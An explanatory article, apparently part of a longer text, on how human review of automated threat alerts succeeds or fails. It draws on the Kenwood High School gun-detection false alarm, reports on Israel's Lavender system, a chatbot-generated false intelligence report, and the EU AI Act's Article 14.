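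Planted test cases give more direct evidence. The agency slips files with known answers into the queue and counts how many threats the reviewers clear and how many harmless cases they pass on as threats. With 100 planted threats, it could estimate a 10% miss rate to within about six percentage points. The files should be invented or long closed, so that nobody faces an investigation because of a test. They should also be rare, because if half the queue were threats, reviewers would probably become more suspicious and the results would not reflect their normal work.

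The agency can also use planted files to measure how much reviewers depend on the score. Suppose it shows the same file to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers, one with a score of 0.70 and the other with 0.10. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second pass the file on, the displayed score alone accounts for the difference of 50 percentage points.

When reviewers give a number, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues use a measure called weight of advice:

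|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Here u₁ is the reviewer's estimate before seeing the model's, m is the model's estimate, and u₂ is the reviewer's final estimate. A customs officer who starts at 0.10, sees a model score of 0.70 and settles on 0.40 has given the model's estimate a weight of 0.5. Whether a high or low weight is good depends on whether the score is right, so it is useful to compare a reviewer's weights on planted cases with right scores and planted cases with wrong ones, because a reviewer who gives both the same weight isn't telling them apart.

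In a blind second review, another person judges a sample of the same alerts without seeing the score or the first decision. Simple agreement rates can be deceptive here. The good reviewer in the first example passes on about 6% of alerts. Two people who each picked 6% at random would still agree on about 89% of cases, because both would clear nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

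If the two reviewers agree on 95% of cases, kappa is about 0.54, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Even a kappa of 1 would not prove them right, since they could share a prejudice.

To find out whether overrides were correct, the agency has to follow up some of the people its reviewers cleared, and it might need to check a great many. In the first example, the reviewer clears 9,508 people, nine of whom are threats. A random sample of 300 of them would include none of the nine about three-quarters of the time. Planted cases are therefore a more practical way to measure missed threats, while follow-up is better for checking whether the planted cases resemble real ones.

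None of these tests can reveal the ten threats that the model never flagged, because the reviewers don't see them. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could catch scores that were too low only because they handled every call. They investigated around 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, which they would never have seen if the county had sent them only the high-scoring calls. An agency whose staff review only alerts has to look for missed threats separately, for example by checking a random sample of unflagged cases.

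## How procedure decides whether human review works

Reviewers can judge an alert correctly and still fail to prevent the harm. In October 2025, staff correctly cancelled an alert about Taki Allen's bag of crisps, but the procedure still allowed the alert to be acted on, and armed police reached him about 17 minutes after the cancellation.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert, software that searches video from existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. According to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in its safety department review each alert, then either validate it and notify the police or cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

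The update gives this timeline for the evening of 20 October:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
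| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Someone at Omnilert had apparently checked the picture first. A company spokesperson said that the image sent to its personnel closely resembled a gun, and that it was "verified and forwarded within seconds", according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*. So the company's reviewers let the false alert through and the district's reviewers caught it. (CBS News puts the cancellation after the police search, but the district and Omnilert both say it came within about two minutes of the alert.)

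Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal reported a cancelled alert, and The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, described its findings. The principal received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators wrote that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal had also tried to contact the safety staff, and said she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

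The threat also sounded much more certain by the time the alert reached the officers. The safety staff knew that software had flagged an object and that three people had dismissed it, but the officers were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon".

The Banner reports that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts have required a call to the police, so the actual odds that an unreviewed alert requires one are at most about 1 to 99. Suppose the safety staff cancel 95% of false alerts and mistakenly cancel 5% of real ones. A cancellation then multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.95, lowering them to about 1 to 1,900.

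Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, and ten of them worked for the police. Some people in the department therefore had the information it needed, but that didn't help the officers driving to the school.

Four students later sued the school district, the police department and Omnilert. According to WMAR-2 News, they allege that the principal overrode the cancellation and that the responding officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns. No court has established either claim. The district and the police declined to comment, and Omnilert said it would respond in court.

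The lawsuit and the inspector general describe different failures, which would need different remedies. If the principal missed the cancellation, clearer messages would help. If she saw it and called anyway, the district has to decide whether a principal may overrule its safety staff. Omnilert says "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That seems too strict, because reviewers sometimes cancel real alerts, and a principal who recognises a gun should be able to call for help. But she should have to tell the police that the safety staff disagreed.

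The district now tells administrators to contact its executive directors if they have concerns. This will help only if the directors answer. The principal had already tried to reach the safety staff.

### What the inspector general could and couldn't settle

The inspector general and Omnilert disagree about why the detector raised the alert. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. Omnilert attributed it to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. An engineer could test both explanations by editing the frame, for instance by removing the bag or moving the hand, and running the detector again.

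The inspector general also concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", and The Banner explains that the software looks for objects without considering a person's race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, because a detector with no input for race could still make more mistakes about dark-skinned hands if its training pictures contained few of them. To find out, an auditor would have to compare how often the software raises false alerts about students of different races, allowing for how often each group appears on camera.

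Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted the police if Allen and his teammates had been white. No test of the detector could answer that question, because it concerns what the principal did after the alert.

The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching on the software, but the investigators couldn't verify this because it provided no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. They recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained all its administrators in November.

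The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. If he is right, reviewers get a false alert every two hours on average, even though each of the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted raises one only about once every two years.

A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought county police to Parkville High School. Staff moved students elsewhere while officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

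### Seconds for each name

Kenwood's reviewers needed less than two minutes to assess a picture of one object. Deciding whether someone belongs to an armed group is much harder, but Israeli intelligence officers reportedly spent only seconds on it.

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had used a system called Lavender to identify people to kill in Gaza. They cited several unnamed intelligence sources. Meyer (2024) summarises the report in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands of civilian deaths*, published by Fortune, which could not verify it.

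According to these sources, Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives from photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many of those characteristics they shared. People with high scores became potential targets, reportedly as many as 37,000 at one point. The training data also included some civil defence workers. If they were among the examples of operatives, the model would have learned to give rescue workers high scores.

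The officers mostly checked that the target was a man. They said they spent so little time on each name because the list was long and most of the people on it were unimportant.

The IDF disputes this account, saying that it does not use AI to pick out militants or to predict "whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said that it directs its strikes only at military targets and military operatives. Outsiders have the NSA's own slides as evidence about SKYNET, but for Lavender they have to weigh anonymous accounts against an official denial.

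### What "90% accurate" could mean

The sources said that Israeli intelligence knew Lavender was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. Without a description of the test, this figure could mean several things. In the table, Lavender is assumed to have scored 2.2 million people, roughly the population of Gaza, and listed 37,000.

| Possible meaning | What would follow |
|---|---|
| 90% of the people on the list were militants | About 3,700 people were wrongly listed |
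| The list included 90% of all militants | Nothing about how many harmless people were on it |
| The model left 90% of harmless people off the list | Roughly 200,000 people were wrongly listed |
| The model classified 90% of everyone correctly | It made 220,000 mistakes of one kind or the other |

The third meaning is impossible, because the list was far too short to hold 200,000 wrong names. The fourth is hard to believe, because it would mean that at least one resident in 12 was a militant. At most 37,000 of the mistakes could be on the list, so at least 183,000 would have to be militants the model missed. The first meaning, precision, is the most natural reading and fits the reported numbers.

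Even then, the figure would depend on how analysts measured it. Suppose they checked a random sample of 300 names and judged 270 of them to be militants. The margin of error from sampling would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the list might contain 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. The analysts' judgments could also be wrong, especially if they relied on the same phone records as the model. The result would hold only for the threshold they tested, because lowering the threshold adds people with lower scores, who are less likely to be militants.

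Checking that each target is a man would remove few of these errors. Suppose 3,700 of the names are wrong and a tenth of those belong to women. The check removes 370 wrong names, leaves 3,330, and raises precision from 90% to about 91%. It can't identify a male rescue worker, or a man who has been given a militant's old phone.

A longer check would have been possible. Checking 37,000 names at ten seconds each takes about 100 hours. At five minutes each, it takes about 3,100 hours, or four weeks' work for 20 analysts. Five minutes is still very little time to decide whether to kill someone, but an analyst could at least look for evidence that the person was a civilian.

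Better review of the names would also not have changed how many bystanders could be killed in each strike. The same sources said the IDF often bombed targets at home and accepted up to 15 or 20 bystander deaths for a junior operative. If 10% of the names were wrong, ten of every 100 strikes would target someone wrongly identified as a militant, while the reported limit would allow 1,500 or more bystander deaths across all 100. The IDF said it does not carry out a strike when the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

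### A chatbot's mistake in an official report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had used AI to produce it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN).

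The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* recounts CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the results into an intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

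The chatbot produced a written finding instead of a score, so it was not strictly a threat classifier. Its answer was harder to check in one respect. With a score, people can at least ask how often such scores are right, but nobody had an error rate for this analyst's question to this chatbot.

The report's format also hid the problem. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, it had the standard layout that military decision-makers are used to trusting. As at Kenwood, armed people received an uncertain machine output stated as fact.

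The mixture of sources may also have been misleading. Signals intelligence and a cargo manifest would normally count as two separate pieces of evidence, and their agreement might reassure a commander. But here the claim about nuclear components came from a single chatbot answer about both. Ten officers could have read and believed the report without adding any evidence.

The news coverage calls for caution for the same reason. Many outlets carried the story, but they relied on CNN, whose sources were anonymous. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence came from, responded to CNN's requests for comment. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

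The late check stopped the operation, but the military may not be able to count on one next time. Analysts and officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how they use AI, and some intelligence officials said its rapid adoption is pressuring analysts to produce reports faster. CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

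A simple rule could move the check to the start. Any report written with AI would have to say so, quote the line of the manifest that supports its main claim, and name the person who compared the two. Before launching an aircraft, a commander could then see whether anyone had read the manifest.

### When no alert arrives

Procedures for reviewing alerts can't help when the software doesn't raise an alert. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old student in the cafeteria, wounded another and then killed himself. The school was using Omnilert's detection software, which did not detect the gun. The company said the shooter had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running the software, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*.

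Omnilert now recommends that schools run the software on every eligible camera where feasible. That would close some gaps but send more false alerts to the same reviewers, and the software still would not detect a gun in a bag.

The shooting also shows how quickly a review must finish to prevent deaths. The student fired ten shots in 17 seconds. The safety staff at Kenwood took one to two minutes to reach the right answer, by which time the student would have finished shooting. Undark describes gun detection systems in which a remote centre validates the image before an alert goes to the police, and the whole process is said to take less than five seconds. The reviewer gets only part of that time, which allows little more than a glance at the picture.

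A school could lock its doors as soon as an alert arrives, since a mistaken lockdown is frightening but brief, and send armed officers only after someone has validated the image. In a real attack, waiting for validation would delay the officers by a minute or two, which is short compared with the 19 minutes they took to arrive after the alert at Kenwood.

### Five conditions for a useful review

These cases suggest that a review can prevent harm only if the reviewer has independent evidence, enough time and the power to stop the action, and if a cancellation reaches everyone who might act on the alert. The agency also needs a record of what happened so it can find the fault afterwards.

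| | Kenwood | Lavender, according to the unnamed sources | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Staff judged the image for themselves | Mostly just the target's sex | Officials examined how the analyst had produced the report |
| Time | Under two minutes, which was enough | Seconds | Enough, but only just before boarding |
| Power to stop | Staff could cancel, but the principal could still start a police response | Unclear | Officials halted the operation |
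| Cancellation reaches everyone | No | Unclear | Yes, before anyone boarded |
| Record | Times of the alert and cancellation, but no training logs | None made public | Officials could trace the claim to the chatbot |

A weakness in one condition can undo strength in the others. Suppose a reviewer with good evidence and enough time recognises 90% of false alerts, has the power to cancel 90% of those, and gets the cancellation to everyone in time in 90% of cases. If these chances are independent, the review prevents only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of needless responses. A reviewer who recognised every false alert would raise this to 81%. Getting every cancellation to everyone in time would raise it by the same amount, and is probably easier.

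The power to stop an action also depends on what happens if nobody does anything. Kenwood's procedure was safer on paper, because the police would stay away until the safety staff validated an alert. But the district sent unvalidated alerts to people who could call the police themselves, so any of them could start a response. It could have sent the alert only to the safety staff and told the principal after they validated it. The principal would then have heard about a real gun a minute or two later, which is a serious delay if the gunman is outside her office. If the district considers that too long, it could instead put the alert's current status at the top of the video page, where someone enlarging the picture would still see it.

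An agency can test whether cancellations work by running a drill. It issues a test alert, cancels it, and records how long each recipient takes to confirm the cancellation. The drill has to include the police dispatcher and the officers on patrol, because officers who are already responding will continue unless the cancellation reaches them. It should also include someone who has already passed the alert on by phone, since cancelling it in the software doesn't notify the person they called.

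### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It applied to none of these cases, because two happened in the United States and the Act exempts military systems. Even in Europe, a school's gun detector might not count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses in education covers matters such as admissions, grading and cheating in exams. But the article is a useful standard for comparison, because it is meant to turn "human oversight" into specific abilities.

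Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

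The article is most specific about the power to stop the system. It sets no minimum time for a review, but it requires oversight to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Under that wording, a few seconds of review would be fine for sorting spam but hard to defend for a decision about someone's life.

It also contains little about independent evidence. The clearest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control. The second person adds little if both people misread a blurred picture in the same way.

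Kenwood's procedure might have satisfied most of Article 14. The safety staff had the authority to reject the software's output, and they used it within two minutes. The article does not explicitly require an organisation to tell everyone who saw the original alert about a reversal. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective without this step, but an organisation could read the article's list of abilities and not realise the step was needed.

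The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Such a log would show when someone issued or cancelled an alert, but it might not show what people did outside the software. Baltimore County Public Schools said nobody took any further action in the Omnilert system after the cancellation at Kenwood. The principal's report to the school's police officer came 11 minutes later.
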